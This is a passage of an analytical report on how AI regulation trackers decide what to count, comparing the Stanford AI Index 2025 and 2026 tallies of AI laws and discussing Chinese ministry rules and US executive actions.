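# How the choice of what counts as AI regulation changes conclusions about global governance gaps

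## What trackers decide when they count AI regulation

AI regulation, in the broadest sense, is whatever governments do to influence how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Over the past decade governments have written many texts for this purpose, from ethics guidelines that carry no penalty to laws with large fines. Universities, international organisations, law firms and trade associations keep databases of these texts, called trackers. An index turns such a list into a score or ranking of countries. Politicians, journalists and scholars rely on the totals when they claim that most countries have a gap in their rules, that states are racing to regulate or deregulate, or that rules around the world are becoming more similar.

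Counts of AI regulation differ, sometimes widely. Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025), in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, collected 116 AI regulations from the United States alone, with a cut-off in October 2023. Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, reviewed policy up to 15 August 2026 and reported that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute. Both are correct because the 116 includes city ordinances, state laws and bills that never passed, whereas the second finding concerns only one kind of federal law. Results can vary even within one publisher's work, as when Stanford University's yearly AI Index ranked countries' lawmaking differently in its 2025 and 2026 editions.

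### The kinds of instrument

"Instrument" is a neutral word for any official text that a tracker might list. Instruments differ mainly in who issues them and who, if anyone, has to follow them.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It bans certain practices and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep documentation and arrange for human oversight. An executive rule is also binding, but a ministry, an agency or a head of government issues it without a new statute. China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are an example. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Alanoca et al., 2025), which compares five AI laws and bills, reports that developers in China must register their models and assess their security before releasing them to the public.

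Much of the law that matters for AI is older or broader than AI. Sectoral law governs one field, including the AI used in it. For example, the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software in medical devices. Technology-neutral law does not name any technology. The employment provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act do not mention algorithms, but the US Department of Justice and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidance on how an employer's AI software could violate them. Procurement rules, such as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making for federal departments, set conditions on the AI that a government buys or uses itself.

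The remaining texts are not binding outside government, and often not inside it either. Soft law means official guidance, principles or codes that carry no legal penalty of their own. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a standard example. A national AI strategy states a government's aims and spending. Singapore's strategy calls for wider use of AI in finance, healthcare, logistics and public services, and sets a target of 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028.

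Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating strategies, voluntary guidance and statutes as interchangeable. A strategy may direct a lot of spending without giving affected people anything to enforce. Voluntary guidance may describe good practice in more detail than any statute, but companies can ignore it without penalty. An instrument's label is also an unreliable guide to how much it constrains companies. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it works through guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and it sets no penalties for private companies. A medical-device rule that never mentions AI may constrain a developer far more.

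### Narrow and wide meanings of "regulation"

Scholars disagreed about what "regulation" means well before anyone applied the word to AI. Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, found three definitions in the main textbooks. The narrowest covers rules that a government issues, together with a mechanism for monitoring and enforcing them, usually a specialist agency. A broader one includes all direct state intervention in the economy. The broadest includes all mechanisms of social control or influence, intended or not and from any source. Black objects that this last definition has no clear limit, since culture and markets also influence behaviour, and that a concept covering everything is of little use to an analyst.

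Black's own definition falls in between. She defines regulation as "the sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others", measured against some stated standard and aimed at some broad result. The attempt need not come from the state or succeed, so an ineffective scheme is still regulation. A voluntary code for AI developers could count if somebody keeps pressing companies to follow it, but a strategy that only funds research probably could not.

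Official bodies also disagreed. Black quotes a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, that covers legal instruments imposing obligations on the private sector and extends to plans, codes and "even some forms of administrative guidance". The British government's Better Regulation Taskforce used a broader definition, counting any government measure meant to change behaviour, including taxes and subsidies. A subsidy programme in an AI strategy is regulation under the British definition, but it is hard to see how it could be under the OECD's.

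*What is regulation?* (Koop and Lodge, 2015) examines how the term is used in the twenty most-cited articles on regulation in each of six disciplines, from economics to sociology. Few of the articles defined it, but Koop and Lodge found broad agreement on a prototype in which public bodies intervene deliberately and directly in the economic activities of private actors by setting binding standards, monitoring conduct and punishing breaches. The AI Act fits this prototype closely. A procurement rule fits it poorly, because the government is mostly regulating itself, and a national strategy hardly fits at all.

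Both a narrow count and a fairly wide one have respectable support in the scholarship. Black thought the choice should depend on what one wants the concept to do, which seems right for trackers too. A compliance officer who needs to know what could get a company fined wants a count of only prototypical regulation. A development agency that wants to know whether a ministry has begun to think about AI has good reason to include strategies. Problems arise when people use a total compiled for one of these purposes as evidence for the other.

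### Four choices behind every total

People who build a tracker have to make four decisions before they can count anything, whether or not they document them. Sloane and Wüllhorst documented theirs, and their sample shows how much each decision matters.

They first had to choose which kinds of instrument to count. They set out to cover legally binding frameworks, and left out general privacy law, rules internal to government agencies, and laws that only create a committee or council. They still included the 2022 US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is not binding, because of the signal it sent to American lawmakers. The exception is understandable, but a similar text from another country would need one too, and readers who see only the total cannot tell that an exception was made. Coverage also depends partly on what anyone has collected. *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, an online catalogue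 of these databases, reports that no single tracker covers procurement rules comprehensively and that coverage of soft law and city ordinances is thin. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, had catalogued more than 160 ethical guidelines before its collection went dormant in 2024. Because of such gaps, users can easily conclude that a rule doesn't exist when no tracker has recorded it.

Trackers must next decide whether to identify laws about AI by searching for keywords or by reading for substance. Keyword searches are quick and repeatable, but legislators do not all use the same words. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) traces nearly every legal definition of AI to one of four families. One comes from a 2018 US defence authorisation act, one from an OECD recommendation, and one, covering general-purpose models, from the EU's AI Act. The fourth uses the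 term "automated decision system" and comes from a 2019 US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, whose drafters were concerned with a decision's effects rather than the technology behind it. A search for "artificial intelligence" could miss a law on automated hiring that uses this language, yet it would include the 2018 defence act, a very large statute of which AI is only a small part.

Reading each document for substance avoids both errors but requires judgement. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, includes only documents that address AI "directly and substantively". General laws qualify only if lawmakers or agencies have tailored them to AI. AGORA therefore leaves out technology-neutral laws that have not been tailored, even if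 courts regularly apply them to AI.

Trackers also decide whether to count whole laws, sections or single provisions, and whether to count copies. Sloane and Wüllhorst began with 138 entries and removed nine as duplicates, mostly bills that legislators had reintroduced word for word or filed with the same text in another chamber or state. A tracker that keeps such copies will report more legislative activity. The definition of a bill doesn't settle whether to count them, since three states that introduce the same text have in some sense acted three times.

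Finally, trackers choose which places and years to cover and whether to count proposals alongside enacted texts. Sloane and Wüllhorst covered Europe, the United States and Canada from July 2016 to October 2023, and included bills that had stalled or failed. Of their 129 regulations, 116 were American, 11 European and 2 Canadian, so any percentage for the whole set mostly reflects the United States. The larger collection in *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) is also uneven. Its 242 documents come from 68 jurisdictions, but 45 of these supply one document each, while four in North America supply 95 and eleven in Africa supply 13. The paper cautions that this pattern reflects regulatory styles and the availability of documents, and does not measure regulatory activity.

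The sample also sets the denominator of every share, so decisions that seem clerical have large effects. If a tracker lists the European Union as one jurisdiction, the AI Act counts once, but if it lists countries, the Act counts for 27 of them, about 14% of United Nations members. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses 24 countries, warns against drawing conclusions about countries outside its sample, but people tend to omit such warnings when they repeat a figure. Proposals raise a similar problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives Brazil's highest legal tier as "hard law", although the country's comprehensive AI text is still a bill. Some figures do not concern domestic rules at all, such as the United Nations' count of 118 countries outside AI governance initiatives, which measures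 participation in international efforts.

### Five nested definitions

A ladder of definitions makes these disagreements easier to handle. Each rung keeps everything that the narrower ones admit and adds something:

1. a comprehensive AI statute with duties on private parties, such as the EU's AI Act;
2. any enacted statute that addresses AI, which brings in Japan's AI Promotion Act;
3. also AI-specific executive rules, which brings in China's Interim Measures;
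4. also older or sectoral binding law that applies to AI, and procurement rules;
5. also soft law and national strategies.

The order runs from the narrowest idea of AI regulation to the widest, and it is not an order of strength.

Suppose ten countries, A to J, have thirty instruments among them. Country A has the only comprehensive AI statute. A, B and C each have one further statute that addresses AI, C and D each have an AI-specific executive rule, and A to F each have one older or sectoral law that applies to AI. The other eighteen instruments are guidelines and strategies, issued in varying numbers by every country except J, which has no instruments. For simplicity, assume every statute and rule binds somebody.

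| Definition | Instruments that pass | Countries with at least one | Countries with none | Share of instruments that bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehensive AI statutes | 1 | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 2. Any AI statute | 4 | 3 | 70% | 100% |
| 3. Also AI-specific executive rules | 6 | 4 | 60% | 100% |
| 4. Also older or sectoral law and procurement rules | 12 | 6 | 40% | 100% |
| 5. Also soft law and strategies | 30 | 9 | 10% | 40% |

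The governance gap is the share of countries with no instrument that counts as AI regulation. It can only shrink or stay the same as the definitions widen down the table, because any instrument that meets a narrow definition also meets every wider one. If Gₙ is the gap under the nth definition, then G₁ ≥ G₂ ≥ G₃ ≥ G₄ ≥ G₅ for any set of countries and laws.

No such rule applies to the share of instruments that are binding, which depends on what each wider definition adds. The widest definition adds only instruments without legal force, so the share must fall at that point if any exist. In the example, it falls from 100% to 40%. "Nine in ten countries now have AI regulation" and "six in ten AI regulations have no legal force" are therefore both true of the same ten countries.

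The two measures can also diverge over time. If J publishes its first strategy and five other countries each add a guideline, the gap under the widest definition falls from 10% to zero, but the binding share also falls, from 12 of 30 instruments (40%) to 12 of 36 (33%). The gap then appears to have closed when measured by absence and widened when measured by legal force, though no binding law has changed. The definition also affects the differences between countries. The country with the most instruments has only one more than the country with the fewest under the narrowest definition, while under the widest, in the original example, A has six and J has none.

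If A repeals its comprehensive statute, the gap rises from 90% to 100% under the narrowest definition, meaning that no AI regulation exists anywhere by that measure. Under the other four definitions the gap stays the same, because A still has another AI statute. A single prominent repeal is therefore not enough to show a global turn to deregulation.

The unit of counting can distort the results as much as the definition can. Suppose A's statute has forty provisions and a compiler counts each one separately but changes nothing else. The total rises from 30 to 69, of which 51 are binding, and the binding share under the widest definition rises from 40% to 74%. The choice of countries can also shrink the gap. A compiler who studied only countries A to F, perhaps because they had the most to study, would report a gap of zero from the fourth definition on. Counting proposals has a similar effect.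 If D and E each had a comprehensive bill before parliament and the compiler counted bills, the gap under the narrowest definition would fall from 90% to 70%, even though no new duties had taken effect.

### The case for counting binding law only

Alanoca and co-authors argue for counting only binding rules as AI regulation, because officials use the term for very different things. The British government's 2023 "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" contained no binding requirement and no proposal for a bill, while the EU backs its AI Act with fines. Someone who hears the same phrase for both may believe that strict rules protect them and may trust AI products more than they should, which they call "a false sense of safety". They add that governments can exploit the confusion by calling weak protections "regulation", and that standards then sink towards the weakest scheme with that label.

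They argue the point but do not measure how many people misread the term. Research on corporate pledges gives it some support. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used its own rubric to score whether 16 signatories had kept their word, making 480 separate judgements from public information. It warns that a public pledge can create an illusion of serious action at a company that changes nothing. If the commitments had been binding rules, a regulator would normally have checked compliance.

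Alanoca and co-authors chose texts that were both binding and specific to AI, and passed over jurisdictions that had only principles or guidelines. The worry about false safety justifies requiring that texts be binding, but not that they be specific to AI. Alanoca and co-authors themselves report that the US Federal Trade Commission has made clear that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that use AI to deny people credit, housing or a job. Applicants turned down by an algorithm therefore have legal protection that a list of AI-specific law leaves out. A tracker that applies both requirements may well create a false sense of danger.

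The usual argument for counting soft law is that it has real effects. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes voluntary standards and principles as quicker to develop and more plentiful than hard law, with some, such as the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, already dominant in their niche. A binding-only count misses most of what governments and standards bodies have written, and it may also miss the early stages of binding law. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025), a study of six Gulf states, describes guidelines as "proto-statutes" that accustom companies to future duties and train the lawyers, auditors and engineers whom a future regulator will need. Alanoca and co-authors themselves provide the best evidence for this view. Ethics guidelines preceded the AI Act in the EU by several years, ethical norms from 2021 preceded the Interim Measures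 in China, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came a year before the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

All three cases come from a sample of governments that did end up drafting binding rules, so they cannot show how often soft law becomes binding. According to the Gulf study, the region's many charters and white papers ask for algorithmic transparency without saying who should audit it, and they overlap so much that a start-up may not know which one to follow. Canada moved in the opposite direction. When the government's AI bill stalled, officials fell back on a voluntary code, an impact-assessment tool and a strategy for the public service. In the United States, the binding order is gone while NIST still maintains its voluntary framework, so a binding rule does not necessarily last longer than a voluntary one.

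A list limited to binding regulation can go out of date quickly. Alanoca and co-authors, for example, picked five frameworks that were in force or "nearing implementation". When they drafted the paper, three had taken effect (the EU's AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 and China's Interim Measures) and two were bills, in Canada and Brazil. They noted this in the paper and added a footnote on later changes before publication.

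As of late 2026, the AI Act remains in force, but another EU law, Regulation 2026/1744, has changed the schedule for several of its duties on high-risk systems. A binding statute can therefore contain duties that do not yet apply. China's Interim Measures are a binding executive rule, not a statute. The American order was included because it required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it.

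Canada's AI and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, never became law. In June 2026 the government addressed parts of the subject separately. Its moves included a new AI strategy (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Bill C-34 would put a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*). Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law and create a regulator able to levy fines of up to 25 million Canadian dollars (Stan, 2026, *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing*). Both bills were proposals at that point, and neither is a comprehensive AI statute.

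Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 has passed the Senate but not the Chamber of Deputies. In July 2026, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after that year's elections. On 1 October, the bill was still before the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Meanwhile, companies in Brazil do face binding AI requirements, which the country's electoral court has imposed for the 2026 campaign.

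That leaves two binding texts out of five, only one of which is a statute. Applying the same criteria again would also add South Korea's AI Basic Act, a comprehensive statute that Alanoca and co-authors mention only as a newcomer. Whether Brazil's bill would stay on the list depends on how long a bill can count as "nearing implementation".

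## How Stanford's AI Index ranked lawmaking differently in 2025 and 2026

The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). One chapter counts the AI laws that countries have passed since 2016. The two latest editions both count statutes that national legislatures have enacted, which is close to the second of the five definitions, but their rankings differ. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) ranked Russia and Portugal joint second with 20 laws each, behind the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted five laws for Russia and left Portugal out. Most of the difference comes from where Stanford's researchers looked and how they decided that a law was about AI.

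### Two ways of finding an AI law

For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI searched the websites of legislatures in 114 countries, Hong Kong and Macao for laws with the phrase "artificial intelligence", translated into the local language, anywhere in the text. A law counted if a national legislature had passed it between 2016 and 2024, it had received the necessary signature or royal assent, and it had not been repealed. When an amendment added AI to an older law, the researchers dated the law to the amendment. They found 204 laws across all 116 places, and 39 of the 114 countries had at least one.

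The 2026 edition covers only the G20, a group of 19 large economies plus the European Union and the African Union, and runs to the end of 2025. Stanford replaced its own keyword search with a procedure run by Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss database of digital regulation. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a software agent searches a fixed list of legislative websites for several terms, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm". Google's Gemini language model reads each text, classifies whether it is legislation relevant to AI, and separates statutes from secondary regulations, executive orders and strategies. The software discards texts below a relevance threshold. The model then rereads the remaining laws, records details such as the sectors they affect, and copies the passages that support its classification. Stanford's researchers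 then checked the included laws by hand.

The additional search terms bring in laws that never use the phrase "artificial intelligence", while the relevance test removes laws that use it only in passing. The net effect on a country's count depends on how its legislature words its laws and on the relevance threshold, for which the appendix gives no figure.

Digital Policy Alert normally counts a much wider range of government action than the AI Index does. It covers more than 50 jurisdictions, according to its *Our Story*. Slides from the St.Gallen Endowment describe a record of more than 10,000 entries, covering action by all branches of government since 2020. Fritz and Giardini (2025) explain in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* that the database follows each policy through its life cycle, so a proposal can enter it before anyone has voted on it.

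One month's entries show how much the AI Index leaves out. Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, drew on the same database to summarise July 2026 in the G20. Their opening summary has five items on AI:

- an EU regulation amending the AI Act
- an agreement among 29 countries to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization
- a Russian federal law on supporting AI development
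- Chinese interim measures on AI services that imitate people
- five bills to amend South Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Index would count only the Russian law, because it is the only one that a national legislature has enacted. A reader who sees that the Index uses "Digital Policy Alert data" could easily assume that it counts all five. The Index also reports American state laws and national AI strategies separately from these totals.

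### The country tables side by side

The 2025 edition printed totals for the top 15 places only. Andorra, in last place, had three laws, so no unlisted country can have had more. The 2026 edition charted 14 countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the figures, lists 18. The four not charted are Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, which presumably have no laws by this count. Indonesia, the remaining G20 country, is in neither edition's data.

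| Country | 2025 edition (laws 2016–24) | 2026 edition (laws 2016–25) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Portugal | 20 | outside the sample |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| Belgium | 18 | outside the sample |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Spain | 11 | outside the sample |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Austria | 7 | outside the sample |
| Philippines | 6 | outside the sample |
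| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| Andorra | 3 | outside the sample |
| Brazil | 3 or fewer | 3 |
| Australia | 3 or fewer | 2 |
| Argentina, Canada, India | 3 or fewer each | 1 each |
| Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 3 or fewer each | 0 each |
| All places covered | 204 | 96 |

The total fell by 108 laws, mostly because the 2026 edition dropped everywhere outside the G20. Six of the dropped countries were in the top 15 and had 65 laws between them. Four smaller places in the 2025 edition's chart for 2024 (Latvia, Hong Kong, the Bahamas and Barbados) had at least six more. The change therefore removed at least 71 laws, about two-thirds of the fall. It cannot have removed more than 102, because the G20 countries had at least 102 of the original 204.

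The sample cannot explain why counts changed for countries that both editions cover. The US count fell by two, although the 2026 edition covers an additional year. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in that year, and Stanford HAI lists it as an AI law, so the 2026 edition must have dropped at least three laws from the old US list. The 2025 edition credited Russia with seven AI laws in 2024 alone, more than any other country that year, but the 2026 edition counts only five over a decade. The text beside the new chart lists Russia and Saudi Arabia among countries that passed very few AI-specific laws, if any, although the chart gives Russia as many as Germany.

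Italy's nine laws in the 2026 edition include one from 2025, so at least two of the ten it had in the 2025 edition are missing. Britain lost at least four and China at least three. Including the American and Russian losses, the 2026 edition dropped at least 27 of the 71 laws that the 2025 edition had counted for these five countries. Legislatures may have repealed a few of them, but the new method probably removed most.

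The new method also found laws that the old one had missed. Japan, South Korea, France and Germany gained 12 laws between them. G20 countries passed only 11 in 2025, including at least two from the United States and Italy, so at least three of the 12 must be older laws. The published totals don't show how much of any one country's rise comes from new laws. South Korea's four extra laws could all date from 2025, while Japan's rise from four to ten could be mostly new laws or mostly older ones that the better search found.

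China's fall from four laws to one is weak evidence of how tightly it regulates AI, because Chinese ministries issue most of the binding rules and the Index counts only what legislatures pass. Among the countries that both editions cover, Russia drops from second to joint seventh in the ranking, and Japan rises from joint seventh to joint third.

### What a keyword admits

The 2025 edition describes five of the laws it counted for 2024, which show that a law could qualify with very little content about AI. The French example is a 2021 law on access to cultural works online, which merged two regulators into ARCOM and strengthened measures against piracy. A 2024 amendment added a mention of AI as a tool that ARCOM can use to detect copyright infringement, so Stanford HAI counted the law for 2024. The edition lists only one French AI law for that year, which must be this one. The law allows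 a public authority to use AI, which is almost the opposite of regulating the technology.

The Belgian example is a royal decree that creates a committee of officials from ministries and public institutions to advise the federal government on AI. It at least concerns AI policy, but it imposes no duties on anyone who builds or uses AI. It arguably should also have failed the edition's own test, because the Belgian government issues royal decrees without a parliamentary vote. The decree is therefore an executive rule, like China's Interim Measures, and the method was meant to exclude such rules.

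The other three examples are closer, to varying degrees, to what most people mean by AI regulation. Austria's law sets up an AI service centre, funded at €700,000 a year, to advise on AI in media, telecommunications and postal services. Russia's sets terms for processing and sharing anonymised personal data to support AI in government, and restricts foreign access to sensitive datasets. Latvia's requires clear disclosure of AI-generated content in paid political advertising. Only the Latvian law plainly puts a duty on private parties because of the AI they use. The editors picked these five to cover a range of issues, so the proportion can't be reliably extended to the other 199.

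A narrower inclusion rule would have cut the list sharply. Sloane and Wüllhorst, for example, left out laws that only create a committee or council. Their rule would have removed the Belgian decree and perhaps the Austrian law. Without knowing how many of Belgium's 18 laws only create such bodies, nobody can tell whether Belgium was an unusually active regulator or a country whose official texts often mention AI.

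The four laws that Stanford HAI describes in the 2026 edition are different. Three are national framework laws on AI, from Italy, Japan and South Korea. The fourth, the Take It Down Act, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. The act is about image abuse, but AI fakes are a large part of its purpose. If these four laws are typical, the relevance test is working as intended. They may well not be, since editors tend to pick their best examples.

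### From two-thirds without a law to a quarter

The choice of sample matters most for the governance gap. In the 2025 edition, 75 of 114 countries (66%) had no AI law. In the 2026 edition, four of 18 (22%) had none. If Indonesia also has no law, the figure is five of the G20's 19 countries (26%). A reader who compared the two editions without accounting for their different samples would conclude that the gap had shrunk by more than half in a year.

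The two editions cover the same 18 G20 countries, so a rough comparison is possible. Under the 2025 rule, at least ten of the 18 already had a law, counting the nine in the top 15 and Australia, which passed one in 2024. At most eight, or 44%, had none. Restricting the 2025 data to the G20, with no other change, would therefore have lowered the share without a law from 66% to 44% or lower. That accounts for at least about half of the apparent improvement, and possibly all of it. New laws and the new method account for any remainder.

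The same arithmetic shows that 67 to 75 of the 96 countries outside the G20 in the 2025 sample, or 70% to 78%, had no AI law. The 2026 edition stopped measuring this gap, so a reader who knows only the newer figure would miss most of the countries without a law.

Even the wider sample represents the world poorly. Stanford HAI says it covered fewer countries than in previous years because it had trouble accessing some legislative databases. The sample omits Nigeria, Pakistan, Egypt and Ethiopia but counts eight territories as countries, including Guam, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man. If none of the eight has an AI law, excluding them lowers the gap from 66% to 63%. Adding the missing countries could raise or lower the gap, but states whose laws are hard to find online are perhaps less likely to have legislated on AI.

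### Where the EU AI Act went

Neither edition counts the EU AI Act, the best-known AI statute in the world. For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI counted laws from national legislatures and left supranational laws for future reports. That edition's timeline of major events describes the Act as a landmark, but the Act is not included in the total of 204 laws.

The change of partner did not fix this. The European Union belongs to the G20, and Digital Policy Alert tracks its laws, but the chart in the 2026 edition has no bar for it, and none of the European countries' totals seems to include the AI Act. Our World in Data's copy of the data also lists only countries. As a result, Law 132 of 2025, which Italy wrote to align with the Act, counts as an Italian AI law, but the Act itself does not, even though it binds companies in Italy directly.

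The 2026 edition also uses "AI law" in two senses. Its timeline lists Italy as the first EU member state to pass an AI law, in September 2025, but its country chart shows ten AI laws for France and five for Germany. Both can be right only if "AI law" means a general statute on AI in the timeline and any statute relevant to AI in the chart.

Counting the AI Act as a law in every EU member state could reduce the gap in the 2025 edition from 66% to 49%. That edition's sample includes all 27 members, and its charts show that at least eight had a national law by 2024. If none of the other 19 did, the number of countries with a law would rise from 39 to 58. The gap in the 2026 edition would not change, because France, Germany and Italy, the only EU members that belong to the G20 as countries, already have laws.

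### The editors' cautions and what happened to them

Both editions warn that a large act counts once however many AI provisions it contains, and the 2025 edition gives the US National Defense Authorization Act as an example. An annual defence act with several sections on AI therefore counts the same as a decree creating one Belgian committee. The 2026 edition adds that the number of laws does not measure their significance, and that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. A footnote says the numbers may differ from the previous year's because the method has changed and the charts now cover only the G20.

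These warnings are fair but incomplete. Those beside the 2025 totals cover undercounting and changes in the sample, but not overcounting, which the edition's own French example illustrates. The 2026 footnote doesn't include the size of the new method's effect or older figures recalculated with that method, so readers have to work out for themselves that most of Russia's laws are no longer counted.

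Others who repeat the totals also tend to leave out the cautions. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, summarised the 2026 edition for clients and ranked the United States first in the G20 with 25 AI laws and South Korea second with 17. The firm kept the reference to the G20, which many summaries would omit, but the passage does not mention that the count is a poor measure of how strong the laws are.

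Our World in Data, a widely used publisher of charts, was more careful. Its notes on the 2026 figures repeat the points about large acts and importance and describe the new search, but they don't mention that the method changed between editions. This omission matters because the chart is cumulative, and a cumulative total should not fall unless laws are repealed. *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) used the earlier edition, and the updated version has the same title with a new year. Together, the two versions show that the United States had passed 27 AI laws by the end of 2024 and 25 by the end of 2025.

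## Binding rules without a statute in China and the United States

Counting statutes measures how often a legislature acts, so it works fairly well where parliament writes most of the rules for companies and badly where ministries do. China is the clearest case, since its legislature, the National People's Congress, has passed no general AI law. The problem in the United States is different, because presidents and agencies issue many AI documents but only some of these documents require anything of companies.

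Stanford HAI's table of AI laws leaves out executive rules for every country, but the 2026 edition of its AI Index counts federal regulations in a separate chart for the United States alone. Readers therefore see 25 statutes and a decade of regulations for the United States, and a single statute for China.

### China's ministry rules

Five main sets of AI-specific measures have taken effect in China since 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued each jointly with other government bodies.

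| Subject | Issuers | In force | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC and three others | 1 March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; register influential algorithms; avoid designs that encourage addiction | Warnings, suspension of updates, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) | CAC and two others | 10 January 2023 | Label content that could mislead; verify users' identities; have users obtain consent before altering a person's face or voice | Those in existing statutes and regulations |
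| Generative AI services | CAC and six others | 15 August 2023 | Use lawful training data; remove illegal content; pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion | Those in existing statutes; otherwise warnings and suspension of the service |
| Labelling of AI content | CAC and three others | 1 September 2025 | Put visible labels on content and hidden ones in the file's metadata; platforms must check for them | Those in existing laws and rules |
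| Human-like AI companions | CAC and four others | 15 July 2026 | Remind users that they are talking to AI; do not foster emotional dependence; assess security and register algorithms | Legal liability for providers |

The fines look small because Chinese law limits the penalties a ministry can impose on its own authority. It can generally issue warnings and public criticism, and fine a company up to a limit that is normally 100,000 yuan, or about 14,000 US dollars. For heavier penalties, the measures rely on statutes about cybersecurity, data and personal information. The personal information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly turnover. Because ministry measures set the duties on AI and older, more general statutes supply the heavier penalties, a count of AI statutes can miss both.

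These rules can be quite specific. The newest measures cover services that imitate a person's character and offer the public continuing emotional interaction, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). They exclude customer-service bots, study aids and work assistants unless those offer that kind of interaction. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that the replies come from AI. The banned practices include encouraging self-harm and using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions, according to 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

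Ten days before the deadline, Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were moving to disable custom features in their Doubao and Qwen chatbots. A statute without penalties, such as Japan's AI Promotion Act, may well have less effect.

The measures also explain why China's rank depends on how a list is compiled. China shares last place among the 14 countries charted in the 2026 edition's table. It would rank near the top of a list that included executive rules and sorted them by date, because three of the five measures were in force before the EU's AI Act. Stanford HAI lists China's labelling rules among the major policy events of 2025 but leaves them out of the table a few pages later.

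A statute-only rule can also include the wrong Chinese text. In October 2025, the legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, effective January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision, but it gives developers no detailed duties. The second of the five definitions counts any enacted statute that addresses AI, so it includes the amended law and excludes the rules on generative AI.

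The third definition, which adds AI-specific executive rules, corrects this, but compilers can still reach different totals. Some would add the facial recognition rules that took effect in June 2025, bringing the total to six. Others might treat the deep synthesis and labelling rules as parts of one regime, since both require labels on synthetic media.

### What the American count contains

Stanford HAI counted one AI-related US federal regulation in 2016 and 58 in 2025. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58, and agencies such as the Department of Commerce issued the rest.

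"Regulation" here covers both agency rules and executive orders. An agency rule, such as an export control, can bind companies directly if a statute gives the agency that power. An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to federal officials. Some orders lead to duties for companies, but many never do. President Biden's 2023 order did, because it used existing emergency powers to make developers report on their largest models. China's measures, by contrast, are addressed to the companies that provide AI services.

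A count of AI regulations can hide whether they add duties or remove them. President Trump signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" on 23 January 2025, three days after another order revoked Biden's executive order on AI. According to the text in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Trump's order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also called for an action plan within 180 days. Stanford HAI counts it as one AI-related regulation for 2025. If Biden's order counted as one for 2023, then creating a set of duties and dismantling it has added two to the total.

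The annual totals have the same problem on a larger scale. The 2025 AI Index counted 59 federal regulations for 2024, Biden's last full year in office. The 2026 edition counted 58 for 2025. The two editions may have used different methods, but a reader who saw only the totals would think little had changed in a year when federal policy reversed direction.

The figure of 28 also seems too high to include only orders mainly about AI. Nine such orders from 2025 are easy to identify. Stanford HAI describes five of them in detail, and the other four concern permits for data centres, government purchasing of AI, a research programme called the Genesis Mission, and AI for childhood cancer. If the count includes all nine, 19 documents remain, and AI is probably a smaller part of most of them.

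### Sorting the actions by direction

Stanford HAI highlights seven federal actions from 2025. The table sorts them by whether they were meant to add or remove duties for private companies, or do neither.

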